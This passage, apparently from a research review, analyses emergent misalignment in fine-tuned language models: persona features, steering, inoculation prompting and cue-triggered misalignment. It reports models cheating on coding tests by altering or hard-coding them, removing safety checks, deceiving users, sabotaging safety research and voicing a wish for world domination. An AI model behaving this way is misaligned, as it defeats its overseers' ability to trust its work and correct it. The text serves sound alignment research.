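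A search that keeps the latents with the largest effects will probably find some that work, so a comparison with other latents is useful. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made one in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on sound advice from the same domains. On Betley's eight questions, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time after training on harmful advice and at most 0.4 percent of the time after training on sound advice.

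Vetter and colleagues looked at the features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of fine-tuned model and chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. Steering with 25 of these made an aligned model misaligned. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features picked at random from those that differed most. The random features reached average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.20 percent at their best settings, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which responds to prompts asking for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. Fine-tuning produced them at most 35 percent of the time.

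The difference in a feature's activity between the two kinds of model did not predict how strongly the feature could steer a model. Ranking features by this difference is therefore a poor way to identify which ones cause the new behaviour.

The features also affected different groups of dispositions. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents made it less accurate. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features led the model to declare itself a world ruler, prescribe how men and women should behave, and call for mass mobilisation.

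### Reward hacking and recovery

One experiment by Wang and colleagues is especially relevant to G because they trained models to do what the coding assistant does when it special-cases 30 February. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of code that passes unit tests by changing them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks during reinforcement learning, because its grader did not catch changes to the tests. By the end of training it cheated about 80 percent of the time, while a comparison model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

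Neither cheating model gave a misaligned answer on the main test. But both became more likely to answer confidently when the question required a tool they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of an objective. GPT-4o also made up more facts about events it could not have known about, but o3-mini did not.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing P4 for training-gaming. Cheating on tests rose together with deception and sabotage of oversight, but the villainous answers typical of emergent misalignment did not appear. The separation may be incomplete, because the toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart. When the team mixed wrong answers into correct ones, the same latent became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 percent for health advice and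 75 percent for code.

Broad misalignment was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent, which was one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. At the end of retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code, although the broad misalignment had largely gone from both. Broad misalignment can therefore fade while more of the habit of writing insecure code remains. On a wider set of tests, some other misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

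### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and Vetter and colleagues found theirs by comparing models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on sound advice. Nadaf looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf first had the model write an answer without any description of the writer, then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations over its words reflected the description of the writer.

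Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so a high overlap is not unusual in itself. But only about 18 percent of what the domains shared about reckless writers lay within what they shared about style.

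The interventions used a version of this subspace at three layers. Let the columns of $Q$ be its directions at one layer, of which there are at most four. To remove the subspace, Nadaf replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

whenever the model processed text during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The replacement was switched off for testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without it.

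| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from a model that is already misaligned | 17.7% | 27.9% with nothing removed, 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Stop weight updates from writing along it | 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary updates |
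| Add its main direction to the original model | 45.4% at the highest usable strength | 0% with a random direction |

In the first result, training without the subspace appeared to remove broad misalignment, but it also removed the narrow behaviour. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave bad financial advice in 90 percent of its scored answers, and the model trained without the subspace never did. Nadaf had required the narrow behaviour to change by no more than five percentage points. The same alignment score measures both behaviours, so anything that raises the score on all answers will make bad advice look rarer. The drop is therefore not independent evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from representing any bad character. The random subspace is also a weak comparison, since the model probably uses it much less.

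When Nadaf added the main direction to the original model, the share of misaligned answers rose with its strength, from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. At least 98 percent of the answers were still coherent. The subspace can therefore produce misalignment without fine-tuning. The evidence that a misaligned model depends on it is weaker, because removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers.

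Keeping activations out of the subspace prevented misalignment, but keeping weight updates out of it had no effect. These results seem to conflict. One possible explanation is that the updates changed the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights then wrote along the subspace. The analysis of superposition also found that pushing activations and updating weights are different operations. The two experiments weren't exactly matched, though, because the one on weight updates trained only two kinds of weight matrix. In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. Misaligned answers fell to 11.5 percent, but bad financial advice also fell, from 80 to 51 percent.

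Fine-tuning on different subjects also changes models in similar ways. Nadaf compared three published models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the behaviour of models trained on the same three subjects. The test used 50 misaligned answers from the medical model, each paired with an aligned alternative. Fine-tuning on financial advice made the misaligned answer relatively more likely in all 50 pairs, and fine-tuning on sports advice did so in 49. These pairs had been selected from the medical model's outputs, but nine of ten further pairs showed the same shift in each model.

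### Measuring the first step

The coupling between two dispositions predicts how a small training step on one will move the other. Nadaf measured something very close to this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each question $q_i$, take a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The model's preference for the misaligned one is

$$m_i(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a_i^+|q_i) - \log \pi_\theta(a_i^-|q_i)$$

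On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. If $L$ is the loss on some training set, the first step therefore points along $u = -\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$, and it changes the preference at the rate

$$r_i = \nabla m_i \cdot u$$

A positive $r_i$ means that the first training step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code in its educational framing, over 75 groups of questions. The first step on insecure code had the larger $r_i$ in 69 percent of them. The framing therefore made a small difference from the start of training, about 7 percent of what the two datasets had in common.

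The controls make this result harder to interpret. The table gives the average cosine between the first step and the gradient of the preference, so the datasets can be compared.

| What the first step trains on | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with answers shuffled so that they don't fit the requests | 0.0317 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
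| Insecure code in an educational framing | 0.0179 |
| Nothing (a random direction) | 0.000003 |

Every real dataset pushed the model towards the misaligned answers, and harmless chat pushed harder than insecure code. Nadaf could not explain this shared push. A positive coupling with misalignment therefore does not show that a dataset is harmful. Someone who measured only the insecure code would have found a coupling thousands of times larger than a random direction's, and might well have taken it as a sign of harm. Only comparing two framings of the same code isolates the effect of apparent intent.

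This difference did not show up in the models' answers either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version. This is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so their control may not carry over to smaller open models.

Across the groups of questions, $r_i$ at the first step correlated at about 0.8 with how far the preference had moved later in training. But the $r_i$ values from one version of the code predicted the effects of the other version nearly as well, so they seem mostly to identify questions on which the model's preference shifts easily, whatever it trains on. The complete weight changes of the three published models had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004, lower than those of the first step on any of the real datasets. Yet these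 models are broadly misaligned, so the direction of the first step does little to explain how they became so.

### Tracing the features to web pages

If the features exist before harmful fine-tuning, text similar to the fine-tuning data may have produced them during the original training. Vetter and colleagues looked for such text in a million web documents from an open dataset, because the developers of their four models haven't published the original training data. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the features that could cause misalignment. The top documents often concerned villains, domination or abuse, while the features for sarcasm responded to mockery on many subjects. The ranking shows what the features respond to, but not that these documents, or others like them, created the features.

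The team then fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature, and the feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases. For three features, they also turned the best documents into question-and-answer pairs and removed leftover web formatting. Training on these pairs raised misalignment to at most 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. Misalignment was higher when GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 trained on these new pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time and incoherent answers less than 10 percent of the time. New pairs inspired by random documents led to 4.0 percent misalignment, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format or the machine-written style.

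Vetter and colleagues say they knew of nobody who had induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report doing so in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used chemistry questions from an online forum, with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both versions caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The data was already in question-and-answer form, which may be why it worked when web pages did not. The effect of the upvoted answers suggests that some of the misalignment had little to do with bad advice.

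Even within one harmful dataset, some examples contribute much more to misalignment than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the influence of individual training examples. Training on one selection of 5 percent of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while another selection of the same size led to a rate of 20 percent.

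### How much depends on the questions

A single misalignment rate can hide large differences in what changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model for eight kinds of behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the domain it had trained on. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they define the shift as

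$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The shift is the fraction of the possible increase that occurred. For example, a rise in deception from 60 to 77 percent gives a shift of 0.425. The table shows the average shift over the datasets for four of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | False claims | Flattery and undue agreement | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
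| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In Ministral, most of the behaviours moved together. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose a good deal while the other three behaviours in the table hardly changed. The measure magnifies changes in deception somewhat, because the models were already deceptive on 46 to 70 percent of these tests before fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset once, so they can't estimate how much the results vary between runs.

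The fine-tuned models also answered Betley's eight questions. The rate on these questions predicted the average size of the shift well, with a correlation of 0.84, but predicted its content poorly. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models trained on wrong mathematics also scored zero, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception. Two fine-tuned models with exactly the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, while chance variation in the test items would account for only about 0.07.

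Answers to the eight questions can also change after harmless training. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, describes models fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Of their coherent answers to the eight questions, 5.9 and 4.5 percent respectively were misaligned, about the same rate as other researchers had found after training on insecure code. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of emergent misalignment without a control. For 12 of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no shift.

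A model's state before harmful training seems to partly determine which questions will later elicit misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' activations on each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. On their two larger question sets, of 320 and 1,414 questions, these activations explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. Nadaf's first-step readings similarly predicted which preferences would move under either framing of the code. If a set consists mostly of questions whose answers shift easily, the rate of misaligned answers will tend to be high whichever harmful data the model trained on. The same model can look much less misaligned on another set.

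## Whether the persona is the unit that training changes

Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The dispositions in a persona predict one another, so if we learn that an assistant mocks its users, we should also expect it to be careless with their data. A drive would be only one of these dispositions. A conscientious engineer who is honest about faulty tests has H, the drive to help, but a con artist who lacks that honesty and needs the user's trust may have it too.

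If training mainly changes personas, H and G don't compete directly. Each gains or loses influence along with the characters that have it.

### Training as evidence about a character

The best-known version of this idea is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The paper starts from the fact that a text predictor can play many characters. In post-training, the stage after text prediction, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the paper, this mostly refines the model's representation of the Assistant.

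The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. In symbols, let $p(k)$ be the weight that the model gives to character $k$, and $\pi_k(y|x)$ the probability that this character would answer $x$ with $y$. Bayes's rule then gives the new weight:

$$p'(k) = \frac{p(k)\,\pi_k(y|x)}{\sum_j p(j)\,\pi_j(y|x)}$$

Suppose the training example is insecure code that nobody asked for, and there are only three possible characters. Each character's starting weight and chance of writing the code are invented.

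| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing the code | After one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious engineer | 90% | 1% | 27% | 0.03% |
| Careless engineer | 9% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 60% | 18% | 75% |

A saboteur would also give harmful answers about money or politics, so those answers become more likely as well. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, and the weights would hardly have changed. This would explain why Betley and colleagues saw much less misalignment when the requests mentioned a security course. Marks and colleagues also cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

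A commenter under *The Persona Selection Model* objects that the account could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not malicious, so the account would have seemed confirmed if the model had stayed harmless. A co-author replies that what matters is the change from the original model. In the table, the saboteur's weight rises from 1 to 18 percent after one example, although the careless engineer is still more likely. The commenter concedes that the bird names are harder to explain away.

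The objection still has some force, because the result depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. If the saboteur had been no more likely than the careless engineer to write the code, its weight would have levelled off at 10 percent. The claim that fine-tuning is literally this kind of updating also seems too strong. If it were true, thousands of examples would put almost all the weight on whichever character writes such code most reliably, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time. Marks and colleagues also doubt the claim.

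Bayes's rule has the same form as the earlier formula for the sickle-cell allele, with probabilities in place of fitnesses. Characters are therefore better candidates than drives for the selection that P3 requires, since each character has its own probability of producing the rewarded answer. But this is an idealisation. A policy gradient step raises rare behaviour much more slowly than the rule would, as the calculation for sampled answers showed.

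### Gateway features

Beckmann and Butlin suggest how a network could carry out such an update. Their account has three hypotheses:

- Persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for personality traits, act as gateway features. Moving along one changes behaviour in almost every context.
- Together, these vectors form a persona space with few dimensions.
- Persona space contains stable regions, and these regions are the personas.

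A model fine-tuned on insecure code may give villainous answers when asked whom to invite to dinner. The code can't have taught it those answers, so the network must already have been able to produce them. According to the gateway hypothesis, fine-tuning made them accessible. This hypothesis fits the finding that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as we would expect if a persona vector were a switch that the network sets early.

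Most of the evidence for a persona space comes from one study, in which Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of three models as the models played 275 characters. Accounting for 70 percent of the variation between characters took four dimensions in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The third hypothesis is less secure, because Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence that models tend to settle into a helpful region or an "evil" one and are hard to move out of it.

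The gateway hypothesis would also explain why narrow training has broad effects. A simple fine-tuning method can add a constant vector $b$ to the activations. If $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is a persona vector, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. To learn only the narrow behaviour, the network would also have to detect coding requests and change its answers only there. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues in which adjusting persona vectors gave gradient descent a steeper path to low loss than learning the narrow behaviour did.

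Changing the persona raises the original loss, though. Nadaf looked for a flat direction, along which training could change the persona while barely affecting that loss, and did not find one. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along weight directions associated with misalignment as along random ones. If training still changes the persona easily, it must be because the change fits the new examples so well.

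### From shared movement to the persona

The argument that training changes personas rather than drives has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many dispositions move together when a model trains on narrow data.
2. One direction in activation space mediates this movement.
3. The direction existed before the fine-tuning.
4. So what training changes is the persona, not the drive.

Premise 1 is true of some models but not others. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, most of Ministral's misaligned behaviours rose together, while Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but changed little in other ways. The persona account predicts very little if its defenders can fit a character to every pattern of change, for example by saying that Gemma moved towards a character who lies but is otherwise decent. They have to specify in advance which dispositions go together, perhaps by measuring which ones occur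 together in the training text.

Researchers disagree about premise 2. Nadaf found that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in nearly the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that no general misalignment direction transfers across different misaligned models. These results may be compatible, because activations can shift in a similar direction even if that direction doesn't control the misaligned answers in every model. Nadaf's three models also started from the same original model. A direction may also be the wrong thing to look for, since a persona is a region in a space of several dimensions. A single direction might represent a trait, such as malice, which is broader than a drive but narrower than a character.

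The evidence for premise 3 is better. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction of their persona space, which separates the usual Assistant from more exotic characters, also exists in models before post-training. Nadaf's subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but Nadaf extracted it from an instruction-tuned model, so earlier post-training could have created it. Marks and colleagues add that researchers may find it easier to interpret features that post-training reuses than features it creates. If so, interpretability studies would make the persona account look better supported than it is.

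Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because training might change both the persona and something narrower. When Wang and colleagues used good health advice to undo broad misalignment, the model kept some of its tendency to write insecure code. If only the persona had changed, restoring it should have removed that tendency too.

### Three rival explanations

Geometric spillover, a rival explanation that involves no character, holds that training spreads to overlapping features. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports related evidence from 12 combinations of model and dataset. Test questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning when their activations in the original model lay closer to the centre of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The earlier formula for a single layer would lead us to expect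 this, because side effects grow with the overlap between inputs. If the harm came from a character present in every conversation, it should depend less on distance, although the persona selection model allows the context to affect which character appears.

Nadaf tested a similar explanation, in which broad misalignment is a by-product of many small weight changes that each serve the narrow task. Spreading the same amount of bad data across four domains instead of one produced more broad misalignment than the combined weight changes and the variety of the data could explain. The persona account predicts this result, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad person than someone who gives it on one. But the result comes from a single model.

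In *Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity* (2025), Wyse, Stone and colleagues proposed instead that the model becomes more responsive to its prompt and sees hostile intent in ordinary questions. Its villainous answers would then be attempts to give users what they seem to want. Harmful examples in a prompt can also make models misaligned without changing their weights, which gives this explanation some indirect support. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an account that treats this effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and notes that instructions to prioritise the context make the effect stronger. The prompt-sensitivity explanation works less well for answers that harm the user, such as reckless advice about their savings.

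In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every item ten times per character. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19 percent of the time. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and 48 percent after training on secure code. Answers from the same character to the same question also became less consistent.

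General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of knowledge, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 items correctly on a simple task that required the same kind of response. But consistency fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code, so fine-tuning in general caused most of that loss.

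Costa and Vicente also measured how many dimensions Qwen3-235B used to represent 1,000 characters. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th main direction, the effective number of dimensions is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The measure is 4 for four equal variances and about 1.7 for variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave it unchanged. At the final layer, it was 10.5 percent lower in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model. This drop was about seven percentage points larger than the drop after training on secure code, but averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. The result is evidence against a uniform shift, but it does not rule out a change in the weights on different characters, which need not be uniform.

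Another of their results conflicts more directly with the persona account. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. After training on insecure code, models that weren't playing a character mostly still rated these values highly. The misaligned models therefore didn't answer like the toxic characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* similarly concludes that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

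One reply draws on Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between roles and personas. A role is a shallow profile that a model adopts on request, and the persona underneath can stay the same. For example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. If the distinction holds, a villain played on request is a poor model of the persona that fine-tuning produces. The reply would be more convincing if researchers could identify that persona without relying on the misaligned answers it is meant to explain.

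### Results that would separate the explanations

Three experiments could help separate the four explanations. The first, proposed by Costa and Vicente, is to fine-tune on harmful data while also training the model to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. The second is to state the user's harmless intent explicitly when asking the test questions. The third is to compare two datasets that are equally close to the test questions and to toxic features, but only one of which suggests a bad character. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the other three play no part.

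| Explanation | Characters kept apart | Harmless intent explicit | Data suggests a good character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift between personas | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Geometric spillover | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Following perceived intent | Misaligned | Aligned | No clear prediction |
| Persona-model collapse | Aligned | Misaligned | No clear prediction |

Training on code in an educational framing resembles the last experiment. The GPT-4o result favours the persona account, but the framing also changes the inputs, so the two datasets may not be equally close to the test questions. Nadaf did not reproduce this result in a smaller model. Intermediate results are likely, because several of these processes could happen at once. For example, Costa and Vicente think collapse can accompany a shift between personas.

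### Where training-gaming would belong

On the persona account, G might belong to one character or to several. Let $g_k$ be how often character $k$ special-cases a faulty test. The assistant's overall rate is $\bar g = \sum_k p(k)\,g_k$, and training can change it in two ways:

$$\Delta \bar g = \sum_k g_k\,\Delta p(k) + \sum_k p'(k)\,\Delta g_k$$

The first sum is the effect of shifting weight between characters, and the second is the effect of changing the characters themselves. (The Price equation splits evolutionary change in the same way.)

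Suppose the assistant is an engineer with weight 0.9, who special-cases 10 percent of faulty tests, or a hustler with weight 0.1, who special-cases 90 percent. The overall rate is 18 percent. Training could raise it to 34 percent by tripling the hustler's weight, or by making the engineer special-case about 28 percent of faulty tests. Someone who looked only at these tests could not tell which change had occurred.

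Other behaviour would reveal which change had occurred. If the hustler lies to users half the time and the engineer 2 percent of the time, tripling the hustler's weight raises the overall lying rate from 6.8 to 16.4 percent. Changing only the engineer's habit with tests leaves it at 6.8 percent. In the first case, G has become more common although no character has a stronger drive to score well.

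The evidence on which of these happens is mixed. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the desire for world domination did not appear. This pattern looks like a shift towards a malicious character. But the cheating models that Wang and colleagues studied gave no misaligned answers on the study's main test, although they became more deceptive in other ways. That test did not count expressing a desire for more power as misaligned, so it could miss a character who games training to gain power.

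A well-meaning character could also game the tests if it believed its developers wanted high scores above all. G would then occur in several characters with little else in common, and strengthening G would not necessarily increase malice.

G might also belong to the system that produces the characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though no character is lying. They call the switching mechanism a router.

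The coding assistant could work the same way. When the tests are sound, a router might select a competent engineer. When a test requires 30 February, it might select one who sincerely believes that February has 30 days. Neither character cares about the score, yet the assistant would pass every test. A commenter under the post suggests training a detector on the Assistant's lies and checking whether it also detects deception by a router. If the detector missed the router's deception, researchers who looked only for a dishonest character would miss this kind of training-gaming.

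On one extreme view, called the masked shoggoth after a fictional monster, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme is what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, in which the model only runs the simulation and every goal belongs to a character. They find some evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. Outside the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 usually continues text much as a model without post-training would. For example, it treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a data file.

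Another of their tests is a problem for the view that the model is still purely a text predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between two requests, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for help poisoning a city's water. The model predicted "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the model before post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text the Assistant wasn't writing. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

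### Longer reinforcement learning

The persona account depends on post-training changing the network relatively little. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require personas. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse their personas because these already provide flexible ways of pursuing goals, and because developers mostly reward answers that a helpful person could give. Both reasons could weaken, since more reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to develop new mechanisms, and tasks such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data may not suit any character from its training text.

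Evidence is mixed on how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. In one comparison of models before and after post-training, fewer than 1 percent of the features were new, but those features could still be important, since a router might need very few. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the impression that the persona account did not become less useful that year, though they report no measurement of this.

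Reinforcement learning might instead distort the Assistant without replacing it. A commenter on the post defends this reading of *AI 2027*, in which training gradually changes what the Assistant means by "honest" and turns useful subgoals into goals it pursues for their own sake. The result would develop from the Assistant but might not resemble any character in the original training text. Its other dispositions would then be hard to predict from how people or fictional AIs behave.

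Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence from a real run of reinforcement learning, in which o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. A character who cares about scores could produce this trend, but so could a router or new machinery with no character behind it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could test repeatedly during such a run whether known persona features still predict which dispositions change together. If the predictions got steadily worse as the model gamed its tests more, the persona would be ceasing to be the unit that training changes.

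## When training can change one disposition and leave others alone

Developers can sometimes get a narrow change from data that would ordinarily cause a broad one, in one case just by adding a sentence to the training prompts. Results like this are the best support for P1 and P4, because they suggest that two dispositions can stay separate in a network even when it learns both from the same examples.

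### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on these answers with different instructions. They then tested the copies with a prompt that asked only for a helpful, concise assistant.

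| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

Every training answer had both traits, yet the inoculated models mostly showed one without the other. The traits separated less cleanly in other conditions. When the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers, the 75 percent figure fell to 35 percent. In GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish also reduced the use of capitals, and the team doesn't know why.

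The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions than a model fine-tuned without inoculation. The two models did about equally well on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

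Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, tested something closer to G. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on solutions that hard-code the answer to one visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passes only that test, the model hacked less afterwards and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, it wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every training example was a hack. But a solution can't be both correct and a hack, so these rates don't measure $b_H$ and $b_G$ separately.

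Inoculation has drawbacks. In a maths task, most of the instructions that made a model less likely to endorse a user's wrong answer also slightly reduced its accuracy. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction removed much of the benefit. In two of six models, inoculation made the unwanted behaviour more common when a prompt asked for it.

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. They warn that the inoculation instruction can also lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies during training.

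### Why one sentence can be enough

The factor $1-p$ from the policy gradient explains much of this. Let the log-odds of a Spanish answer be $w + cz$, where $z$ is 1 if the prompt asks for Spanish and 0 if it doesn't. Training on one Spanish answer changes the two weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta c = \eta\,(1-p)\,z$$

Suppose $w = -5$ and $c = 8$. Without the instruction, the model answers in Spanish 0.7 percent of the time, and one step raises $w$ by $0.99\eta$. With the instruction, it answers in Spanish 95 percent of the time, and the step raises $w$ by only $0.05\eta$. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to write in them. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure for a general change in the model.

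Azarbal and colleagues instead deleted the instruction to pass the tests, which would have made the training text more surprising and the updates larger.

The formula also points to a weakness. The inoculated step raises $c$ as much as $w$, so some of what the model learns depends on the prompt.

### A trait that waits for a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how strong this dependence can be. They took training data that can make a model identify as Hitler and added an instruction to answer personal questions as some famous person of the 20th century might. When they tested the models without the instruction, none identified as Hitler, and 2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 11 percent for models trained without the instruction. When they included the instruction in the test, the models identified as Hitler 90 percent of the time.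 Some other test prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13 percent.

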